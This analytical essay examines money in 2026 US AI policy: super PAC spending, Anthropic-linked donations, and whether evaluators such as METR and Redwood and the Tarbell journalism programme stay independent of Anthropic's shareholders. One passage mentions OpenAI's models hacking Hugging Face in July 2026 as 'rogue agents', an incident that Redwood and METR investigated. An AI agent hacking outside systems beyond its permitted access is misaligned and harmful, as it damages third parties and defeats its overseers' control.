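Sacks's spokeswoman told the Times that the claim of a conflict of interest was false. She said that he had followed the rules, that ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investments to sell, and that government service had cost him money. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger". If his spokeswoman was right, he broke no rule, and he may well have lost money by selling in a rising market. But a waiver lets an official work despite a conflict of interest without removing the conflict.

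Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in September 2025 asking Sacks how many days he had worked, because special government employees may normally serve no more than 130 days a year. By July 2026 he had left the advisory post and was co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Craft's investments include Replit, a start-up that, like Anthropic, sells AI coding tools. When Sacks says that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, he is partly defending companies he owns.

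Sacks's influence on policy is easier to establish than the donors', because he advised the president directly. It is harder to show that the policies made him richer. The state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most start-ups would save little if Congress abolished the laws. A critic of Sacks, like a critic of Tallinn, would have to show how much a particular rule changed the value of particular shares.

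### Leading the Future

In August 2025, two months before Sacks's accusation, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to put $100 million into politics. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would align with Sacks's position on regulation.

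Leading the Future's main goal is to have Congress pass a single federal framework that would preempt stricter state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The group has one affiliate for backing Democrats, another for Republicans and a third for candidates who favour data centres. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

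Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings show that the network's committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million for or against candidates in 50 races. About 93% of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Smaller donors included the AI search company Perplexity. The lead committee had raised nearly all of its money by the end of March 2026, when Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put its total at $75.5 million.

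The network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include pledges and money for the nonprofit, which the committees don't have to report to the FEC as income.

Andreessen and Horowitz run a16z, the venture firm that published Sacks's interview about a "regulatory capture playbook". The firm has invested in OpenAI, and also in Cursor and Thinking Machines, the two start-ups that Sacks gave as examples of companies building on a Chinese open-weight model. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI. The bootleggers in his version were chief executives who wanted rules to shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He did not include venture capitalists who wanted fewer rules, though they also have money at stake.

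Brockman is OpenAI's president and a shareholder. If the couple own 2% of OpenAI, a figure assumed only for illustration, preemption would have to raise the company's value by $1.25 billion for them to earn back their $25 million. That is a small change for a company of OpenAI's size, so a profit motive is possible.

But Brockman's donation counts against the theory of raising rivals' costs. OpenAI can afford audits and tests about as easily as Anthropic can. If such rules protected the largest developers from competition, OpenAI's shareholders should have welcomed them. Instead, OpenAI's president, who has billions of dollars at stake, paid to stop them. He may have thought that the rules would slow OpenAI down, or that Anthropic would benefit more.

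The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million in 2026. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so and felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had become, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). He had said that he made his earlier donation in a personal capacity. Ten days before he told staff about his plans, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group represented its views.

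### Anthropic's gifts

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that promotes AI safeguards and is linked to several super PACs. Anthropic (2026) wanted the group to support policies including transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models, export controls on chips and a federal framework. It opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. By October its leaked draft bill would also have overridden the main state laws. The two camps had therefore moved closer on preemption and were arguing more about what should replace the state rules.

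Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, saying that good governance meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". This is true of the transparency rules but less convincing for export controls on chips, which would do Anthropic little harm and could hold back its Chinese competitors.

In July Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million and said the group could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement of the first donation had not mentioned this condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates. A week after the first donation, the group's Democratic arm began spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running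 for Congress (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)).

Anthropic's condition limits how its own money can be spent, but the money may still have helped pay for elections indirectly. For example, a group might have $10 million that it can spend on anything and plan to use it for public education. If a company then gives the group $20 million for education alone, the group can move its original $10 million to campaigns without breaking the company's condition.

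Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least $60 million came from others. As a social welfare organisation, the group does not legally have to name its donors publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included early investors in Anthropic. Build American AI, which is on the other side, is just as opaque about its donors.

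### Gifts from executives and staff

Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, Baeza Garcia reported in July. He and five Anthropic employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). FEC filings show the super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

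Amodei could plausibly profit from such a donation. He owns about 1.3% of Anthropic and has promised to give away 80% of his shares. The fifth he means to keep would gain enough to cover his $1 million if the donation raised the company's value by about $375 million, or 0.025%. This calculation doesn't apply to Moskovitz and Tuna, because they can no longer keep any gain on the shares they gave away.

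In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that collects voluntary donations from employees and gives to candidates of both parties. Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many large companies have similar committees.

In the same month, Michelle Valentine, who is married to the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, started giving to Republicans. Shultz found in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026) that she made more than half a dozen maximum-size donations while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Brown had given small sums to Democrats and was now Anthropic's go-between with the White House. If Valentine's donations had a business purpose, it was probably to stop the government from punishing Anthropic, a goal that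 has little to do with burdening competitors.

Some of the largest donors among OpenAI's employees broke with Brockman, the company's president, and gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him, according to Pho and Waldron in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (2026). In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to Leading the Future. Many OpenAI employees hold shares or similar rights in the company. If regulation would make those holdings more valuable, as a critic could argue, then Brockman was spending $25 million against his own financial interest.

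### What the election money bought

The two networks fought hardest over Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated a slightly lower total of $21.3 million from FEC records, more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries. If Public First respected Anthropic's condition, most of its money for Bores must have come from other donors.

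Leading the Future could claim a victory when Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result might still have frightened other legislators, which was one purpose of the strategy. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same strategy in 2024, building up a huge fund to punish its opponents.

The networks were much more cautious in the general election, and by late October had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

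AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported that most of the money in competitive races backed losers, and argued that such groups improve their record by spending on races their preferred candidates would have won anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories.

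Public First overstated its success when it called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most Republicans backed by either side lost, in a year when voters preferred Democrats. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same night. Popular anger probably did more than Public First to defeat Leading the Future's candidates.

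The elections are therefore poor evidence that either side can buy the rules it wants. Nobody has connected either network's spending to a law that Congress passed. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections, which it might spend more effectively on lobbying for preemption in the new Congress than on television advertisements.

### Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor on the other side

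Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor who founded the venture firm 8VC, warned of an oligopoly in September 2026. He was criticising efforts by people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI to fund outside groups that want stronger regulation, according to Brock's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (2026).

He backed this view with money. Lonsdale was among the main donors to Leading the Future in 2025, according to NOTUS.

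Both the warning and the donation go against the interest that critics attribute to Tallinn. But Brock describes Lonsdale as a small investor in Anthropic, and Lonsdale has many other technology investments. Suppose he had $5 million in Anthropic and $200 million in start-ups. A rule that raised Anthropic's value by 1% and lowered the start-ups' value by 0.1% would gain him $50,000 and cost him $200,000, so opposing it would serve his interests.

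Lonsdale praised Amodei and said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, though he evidently distrusts its lobbying. Tallinn similarly praises the company's attention to safety but wants to stop it training new models.

His example makes it harder to infer a donor's politics from a list of investments. Doing so would require knowing the donor's whole portfolio, including shares in companies that compete with Anthropic, buy from it or sell to it, and how each rule affected each company. Moskovitz's politics may be similarly hard to infer if he still owns a large amount of Meta stock.

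### Whether the critics' interests clear the donors

Supporters of the AI safety donors can reply that their accusers have conflicts of interest too. The table lists some of the people and companies with money on both sides.

| Giver | Interest in AI companies | Political gift | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Run a venture firm with many AI investments | $50 million to Leading the Future | Lighter rules |
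| Greg and Anna Brockman | His OpenAI shares | $25 million to Leading the Future | Lighter rules |
| Joe Lonsdale | Anthropic shares and other technology investments | A donation to Leading the Future | Lighter rules |
| Anthropic | Its own business | $40 million to Public First Action | Stronger rules |
| Amodei and five employees | Jobs and shares at Anthropic | Over $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC | Stronger rules |
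| A group of OpenAI employees | Jobs at OpenAI | Over $200,000 promised to the Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats companies and investors on both sides as interested parties. It found that they had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the elections. The centre wants tighter limits on money in politics, so it had no need to take either side.

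The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks owning AI shares is enough to discredit a donor, because that standard would also discredit Sacks, Andreessen, Horowitz and Lonsdale, along with Tallinn. It is also fair to ask why a critic notices only one side's money.

The accusers' financial stakes don't show that the safety donors' judgment is sound, since both sides can be biased. A legislator who learns that Leading the Future's donors own AI shares has a reason to distrust its arguments, but no new reason to trust a policy group whose funder invested in Anthropic.

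Their interests also differ in size and kind. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the profits on their Anthropic shares. Andreessen, Horowitz and their partners promised in 2012 to give away at least half of their venture capital earnings, which would still leave them a great deal. Tallinn's position is closer to theirs, because nobody knows how much of his Anthropic fortune he will keep.

The donors' financial interests are a more serious problem than those of the super PACs' backers in one respect. Officials expect neutral advice from the policy groups and fellows the donors fund, so a hidden interest does more damage there. Few people expect neutral advice from a super PAC, and it has to report its donors to the FEC, though some of the money may come from a nonprofit that does not name its own donors. Sacks's conflict was worse than either by this measure, because the president and the public were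 relying on him to judge what was good for the whole country.

### When a company pays directly

Anthropic makes gifts and lobbies directly, without a philanthropist in between, so the charge of self-interest is simpler. Any gain belongs to the company's shareholders, so there is no need to work out how much of it a donor would keep. Critics still have to show that the advocacy produces a rule and that the rule raises Anthropic's value.

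A company also has a stronger financial reason to pay for advocacy than any early investor does. An investor who owned 0.5% of Anthropic and spent $1 million on advocacy would break even only if the company's value rose by $200 million, because other shareholders would receive 99.5% of the gain. If Anthropic spent the $1 million, its shareholders as a group would break even when the value rose by $1 million. An investor who cared only about profit would prefer that the company pay, because the other shareholders would then cover most of the expense.

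Anthropic can easily afford its $40 million in donations, which equal about eight hours of its average revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Tallinn's 2025 grant round recommended $4.9 million for five policy and advocacy groups. If those grants were meant to make Anthropic more valuable, they had become a small and inefficient addition to what the company could do for itself.

The grants could still have more influence than their size suggests, because a legislator is more likely to believe a nonprofit than a company asking for rules about its own industry. Anthropic may have had this in mind when it gave to Public First Action instead of relying only on its own lobbyists. But Anthropic announced the gift, so officials can discount the group's advice if they think the money influences it. They can discount advice from an early investor's grantees for the same reason only if they know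 about the investment.

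## Evaluators, journalists and advocates paid from Anthropic shares

By September 2026 critics had extended the charge to the people Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn fund, and this version could be true even if the three donors kept no profit. When Anthropic's value rises, a foundation that owns its shares has more to spend, and its grantees can hope for larger grants. Some of the donors' grantees test AI models, report on AI companies or advise legislators about them. If they expect money from Anthropic shares, they also have a conflict of interest, because they have a private interest in the company's success while other people rely on their judgment. Moskovitz and Tuna's gift of their shares to a nonprofit does not remove this conflict, and may have created it.

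### Bass's argument

On 14 September Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. Nearly six million people saw the post within days, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who dismisses predictions of AI catastrophe, reposted it.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Amodei wants outside evaluators to assess Anthropic's models, and Bass wrote that Amodei had proposed METR for the job. But according to Bass, METR depends on money from Good Ventures Foundation, which he believes holds mostly Anthropic stock. The same funders support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Bass argued that Tarbell's reporters frighten the public, that METR then gains authority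 as the remedy, and that both groups receive more money as Anthropic grows. He concluded that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll" and that all of these groups need the company to survive.

Three days later the Washington Examiner published a similar report, Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. It claims that "allies" of Anthropic back these organisations. This is easier to defend than Bass's claim, because an ally can be anyone who wishes the company well, but it is also less damaging, because an ally may have no financial interest in Anthropic.

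Bass described a self-reinforcing loop, which works only if the alarm makes Anthropic more valuable, and it does not. The state laws passed so far would hardly change the company's value, and fear of its models may have encouraged the export controls of June 2026, which reduced its sales. Anthropic's shares rise because customers buy Claude, not because grantees issue warnings, and foundations that own the shares can then spend more on AI safety. That funding could still make grantees reluctant to criticise Anthropic.

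Bass also treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as a product of the loop. Coxon, a researcher, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting competition before safety, and it is hard to see how that accusation would help Anthropic's business.

### Who pays METR

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's published list of supporters. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large grant, which came through a joint funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so Bass's remark about the payroll is wrong if taken literally.

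METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It needs some of this access to test the models, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access, so METR does not depend on one company for it.

METR has older ties to Moskovitz's philanthropy. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022, when Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, was an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's biography of him.

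METR has better-documented links to other Anthropic investors, whom Bass did not mention. It thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and Tallinn supplied all the money in that fund's 2025 round. Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR, is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first funding round. Schmidt made his fortune at Google, and his foundation would survive the collapse of Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR does not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could easily manage without these donors.

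METR has tightened its donation rules as Anthropic's employees have become richer. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR was then open to gifts from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was much stricter than this. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

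The stricter rule may cost METR a lot of money. At the listing, Anthropic's staff held options and other awards covering about 2.9 billion shares, worth up to $240 billion before the cost of exercising the options. If they had given METR 0.01% of that, it would have received $24 million. METR would have kept the old rule if it mainly wanted to profit from Anthropic's growth.

But the rule covers employees, not investors. A junior Anthropic engineer cannot give METR $100, while someone who owns billions of dollars in Anthropic shares but doesn't work there can apparently give it millions. METR says that in its reports on companies it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It could address this one by publishing the size of the larger gifts it receives and asking major donors whether they own shares in the companies it assesses.

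A week after Bass's post, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacked METR on different grounds. It objected to the political views of METR's chief executive, such as support for open borders, and to METR's work with RAND, a research institution that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Any influence from that money would give RAND a reason to please the government, not Anthropic.

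Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but readers of the accounts know about it and the law sets the auditors' duties. Funding from donations leaves METR freer to offend a company, but makes its interests harder to see.

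### Redwood and the investigation of OpenAI

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, has a more direct link to Coefficient Giving, which gave it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, whom TNW calls Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. METR lists Greenblatt among its own technical staff, so either he has moved or he works for both.

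If Good Ventures Foundation owns the Anthropic shares, Redwood's main donor had a financial interest in the success of OpenAI's closest rival. The worry would then be that the evaluators were too harsh on OpenAI, whereas critics of Anthropic worry that its evaluators will be too gentle. OpenAI evidently did not expect harsh treatment, since it chose these evaluators, but it may have had little alternative because few organisations can do this work, and Coefficient Giving helped several of them get started.

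### Who pays the reporters

Bass's claim about Tarbell is better supported, because both of the donor groups in question have funded it. Coefficient Giving gave Training for Good $999,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career journalists, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder in 2024 and 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, in 2024.

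The money for this journalism probably did not come from Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving had made the $999,000 grant by February 2025, around the time that Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares away, so the money almost certainly came from their Facebook fortune. Tallinn has found it hard to sell shares in private companies, so his grants probably came from other investments too. Future grants may come from Anthropic shares. Like METR, Tarbell refuses contributions from frontier AI companies and their employees, but the policy that Transformer quotes does not mention investors.

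Tarbell's best-known controversy involved OpenAI. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a reporter Tarbell was paying. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. OpenAI objected to the source of the reporter's pay, not to the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told the Washington Examiner that the centre kept "strict editorial independence" from its donors and that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy from Tarbell (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*).

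Crosson's reply answers the claim that donors dictate articles. Editors at NBC or *Time* decide what to publish, and they have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. But a donor can still influence the news by paying for more reporters on one subject than newsrooms would otherwise hire. Readers can take this into account only if the newsroom discloses who paid, which NBC did not do until a company complained.

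Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder and that Transformer keeps its editorial independence. Its coverage of Anthropic supports the claim of independence. In March 2026 it published an article that examined whether donations from Anthropic's staff would compromise the groups that oversee the company, and that disclosed Transformer's own funders. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, also wrote one of the harshest criticisms of Anthropic's draft federal bill.

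### Advocates and inflated totals

The funding of some advocacy groups is harder to check. The Secure AI Project, which promotes state AI safety laws, does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Nick Beckstead, who leads it, worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years. A spokesman said that the group was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wanted guardrails on AI, but neither point identifies the donors. One source of funding is public, since Tallinn's 2025 grant round included the group.

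Critics have also exaggerated how much the donors spend. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The New York Post reported the claim in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

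The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's March estimate of everything that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away for any purpose, so much of it may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. The $5.9 billion in spending that the Post attributed to the network also seems to include giving unrelated to AI, because Coefficient Giving is a major funder of global health and has given away about $7 billion in its whole history. The Post put the gifts to candidates, AI safety groups and nonprofits that hide their donors at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

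### If Anthropic failed

Bass predicted that if Anthropic went under, many of METR's funders would too. This looks wrong for Good Ventures Foundation, even if it owns Anthropic shares, because it probably had about $9.6 billion of other assets in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, but TNW reports that about half is a one-off increase for global health charities. At $1 billion a year, the foundation's other assets would last more than nine years without any investment returns or new donations.

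The foundation would still lose billions of dollars in a collapse. Its grantees may already be expecting that money, and some of them would have to cut staff. In a more careful version of Bass's argument, TNW said that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, so its budget will rise and fall with them. TNW thought a crash would cut the money for oversight just when the case for it was strongest. A foundation can prevent much of this by selling some of its shares while the price is high.

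### The founders' and employees' money

Until 2026, AI safety donations came mostly from older fortunes made in Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency. People at Anthropic may soon have far more to give. The seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. They have pledged to give away 80%, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, or 16 times what Coefficient Giving has given away so far. Transformer's March estimate of the pledge was a third as large because investors then valued the company at $380 billion.

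The pledge is a public promise that nobody seems able to enforce. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press for ABC News that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan of *Inside Philanthropy* was more confident that Anthropic's founders would follow through, asking Transformer, "what else are you going to do with all the money?"

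Anthropic founder Dario Amodei has already given away some of the shares listed under his name. Lichtenberg found in the company's listing documents that 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the assets while the donor recommends where the money should go. Amodei cannot take these shares back, but he still votes them. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price, or about 2% of what he has promised to give.

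Employees can also give shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with Class N stock. Class N shares carry almost no voting rights, but according to Anthropic's filing, they generally convert to ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that receives them therefore gets money but not influence over the company. Anthropic's other shareholders pay for part of each matched gift, because the match dilutes their holdings.

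EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that all these pledges and a new company fund would commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The founders' pledge accounts for about 8% and the fund for 5%. If the estimate is right, most of the remaining 7%, worth about $105 billion, must come from employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts.

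### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

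The fund would control 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. The drawback is that a company can usually change the plans of a business it owns, whereas US law requires a charity to use its assets for charitable purposes permanently. As of October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money. It had promised that the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad, but that promise would still allow grants to think tanks, journalists and evaluators willing to take them.

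The extra 2% would give recipients an unusually strong interest in Anthropic's growth. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion. If the company's value then rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of $2.25 trillion, or $157.5 billion. The fund would have more than doubled, while an ordinary shareholder's investment would have grown by about 50%.

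| Source | Size at the listing price | Is it binding? | Who chooses the recipients? | When can the shares be sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | No, except for shares already given away | Each co-founder | Mostly from spring 2027, if they face the same limits as other staff |
| Employees' gifts and company match | Perhaps $105 billion, including pledges | Gifts are; pledges may not be | Employees, often through donor-advised funds | Mostly from spring 2027 |
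| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Needed stockholders' approval; further shares are optional | Undisclosed in October 2026 | No date announced |

Little of this money can have reached evaluators or journalists by the end of 2026. Many employees may not sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The October filing named all seven co-founders as possible sellers in the listing, but existing holders planned to sell only about 24 million shares in total. But Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

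### Donations through other people's funds

Organisations that refuse gifts from AI companies' staff may still receive their money indirectly, because many wealthy donors give to an adviser or a pooled fund, which then chooses the grantees. Transformer expected four such organisations to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. METR lists Longview's pooled funds and Astralis among its supporters, and Longview has also donated to Tarbell.

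METR bans gifts made "at the direction of" frontier company employees, which should stop an engineer from giving Longview $1 million on condition that METR gets it. Whether the ban applies is less clear if the engineer attaches no condition and Longview later sends METR money from the same pool of donations. The engineer then has less influence over METR, because Longview makes the decision. But if Anthropic employees supply most of the pool, Longview has a reason to keep them happy, and METR has a reason to keep Longview happy.

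Anthropic's revised safety policy recommends that AI companies hire independent reviewers, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. A strict reading of "financial interest" might exclude nonprofits that rely on such donations, while a looser one would exclude only those that own shares.

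Transformer found no published rule from three safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and FAR AI, on donations from AI companies' staff. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies themselves.

### Coefficient Giving's answer

Semafor published an interview with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, less than two weeks before Bass's post. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, mentioned the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He did not think his organisation had the same personal stakes in the dispute as the other players, and said it tried to share notes and stay on good terms. Its interests overlapped with those of the OpenAI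 Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues.

Berger's reply is mostly right about the past, because most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, which Moskovitz made at Facebook. It is less reassuring about the future. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main channels through which the new AI fortunes would probably reach charities. Asked how large it might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors were individuals who would make their own choices. The published interview did not discuss who owned the couple's former Anthropic shares.

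Berger argued that philanthropy has a role in overseeing AI because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. He added that regulators might later hire the people philanthropists were training. A critic would see that as another way for donors to influence regulation. But someone has to pay for the expertise before governments do, and AI companies, the obvious alternative, would be worse funders.

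### Findings that hurt Anthropic

Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published findings that could embarrass the company, which one would not expect if Anthropic or its shareholders controlled these groups. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

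The Associated Press opened its story with the contrast between Anthropic's pace and Amodei's public position. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. An evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll" would have been very unlikely to supply that story during preparations for a record share sale.

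The criticism of the August report is stronger evidence than the finding that Anthropic was speeding up. Investors may have welcomed news of faster progress, because it could mean better products. But no shareholder would want the public to hear, before a listing, that the company's own account of a serious danger was too mild.

Anthropic also kept some power over what METR could publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders can't judge the redacted evidence. Losing access to a company's internal data could be a worse threat to an evaluator than losing a donor, and Anthropic can make that threat even if it owns no part of the evaluator and gives it no money.

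The statement called Anthropic unsafe even though the groups behind it had received money from the company's shareholders. Tallinn's 2025 grant round included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, and MIRI, whose president signed it. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023, when Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares.

But the statement is better evidence about the donors than about their grantees' independence. Tallinn wants Anthropic to stop training new models, and Moskovitz wants it to slow down. A grantee who attacks Anthropic may be saying what these donors want to hear, so the statement does not show that grantees would defy them. Stronger evidence would be a grantee publicly arguing against a policy its main donor supports.

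### Selection and self-censorship

A funder can shape a field in Anthropic's favour without telling grantees what to write, by choosing people who already think it is the most responsible AI company. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving could have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether protests work. Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funds MIRI, which wants a halt, but his choices are poor evidence of what Coefficient Giving or thousands of Anthropic employees will do.

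Self-censorship is harder to detect, because readers can't see what was left out. An evaluator might publish a critical report but drop the one question that could delay a product. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an independent evaluator would publish a finding like METR's 50% of the time, and one under Anthropic's control only 5% of the time. If both kinds of evaluator seemed equally likely beforehand, publication makes independence ten times as likely as control. But an evaluator that suppresses only its most damaging results might publish the finding 40% of the time. If that kind seemed as likely beforehand as an independent one, publication makes independence only 1.25 times as likely. A single critical report can therefore be strong evidence against control but only weak evidence against milder pressure.

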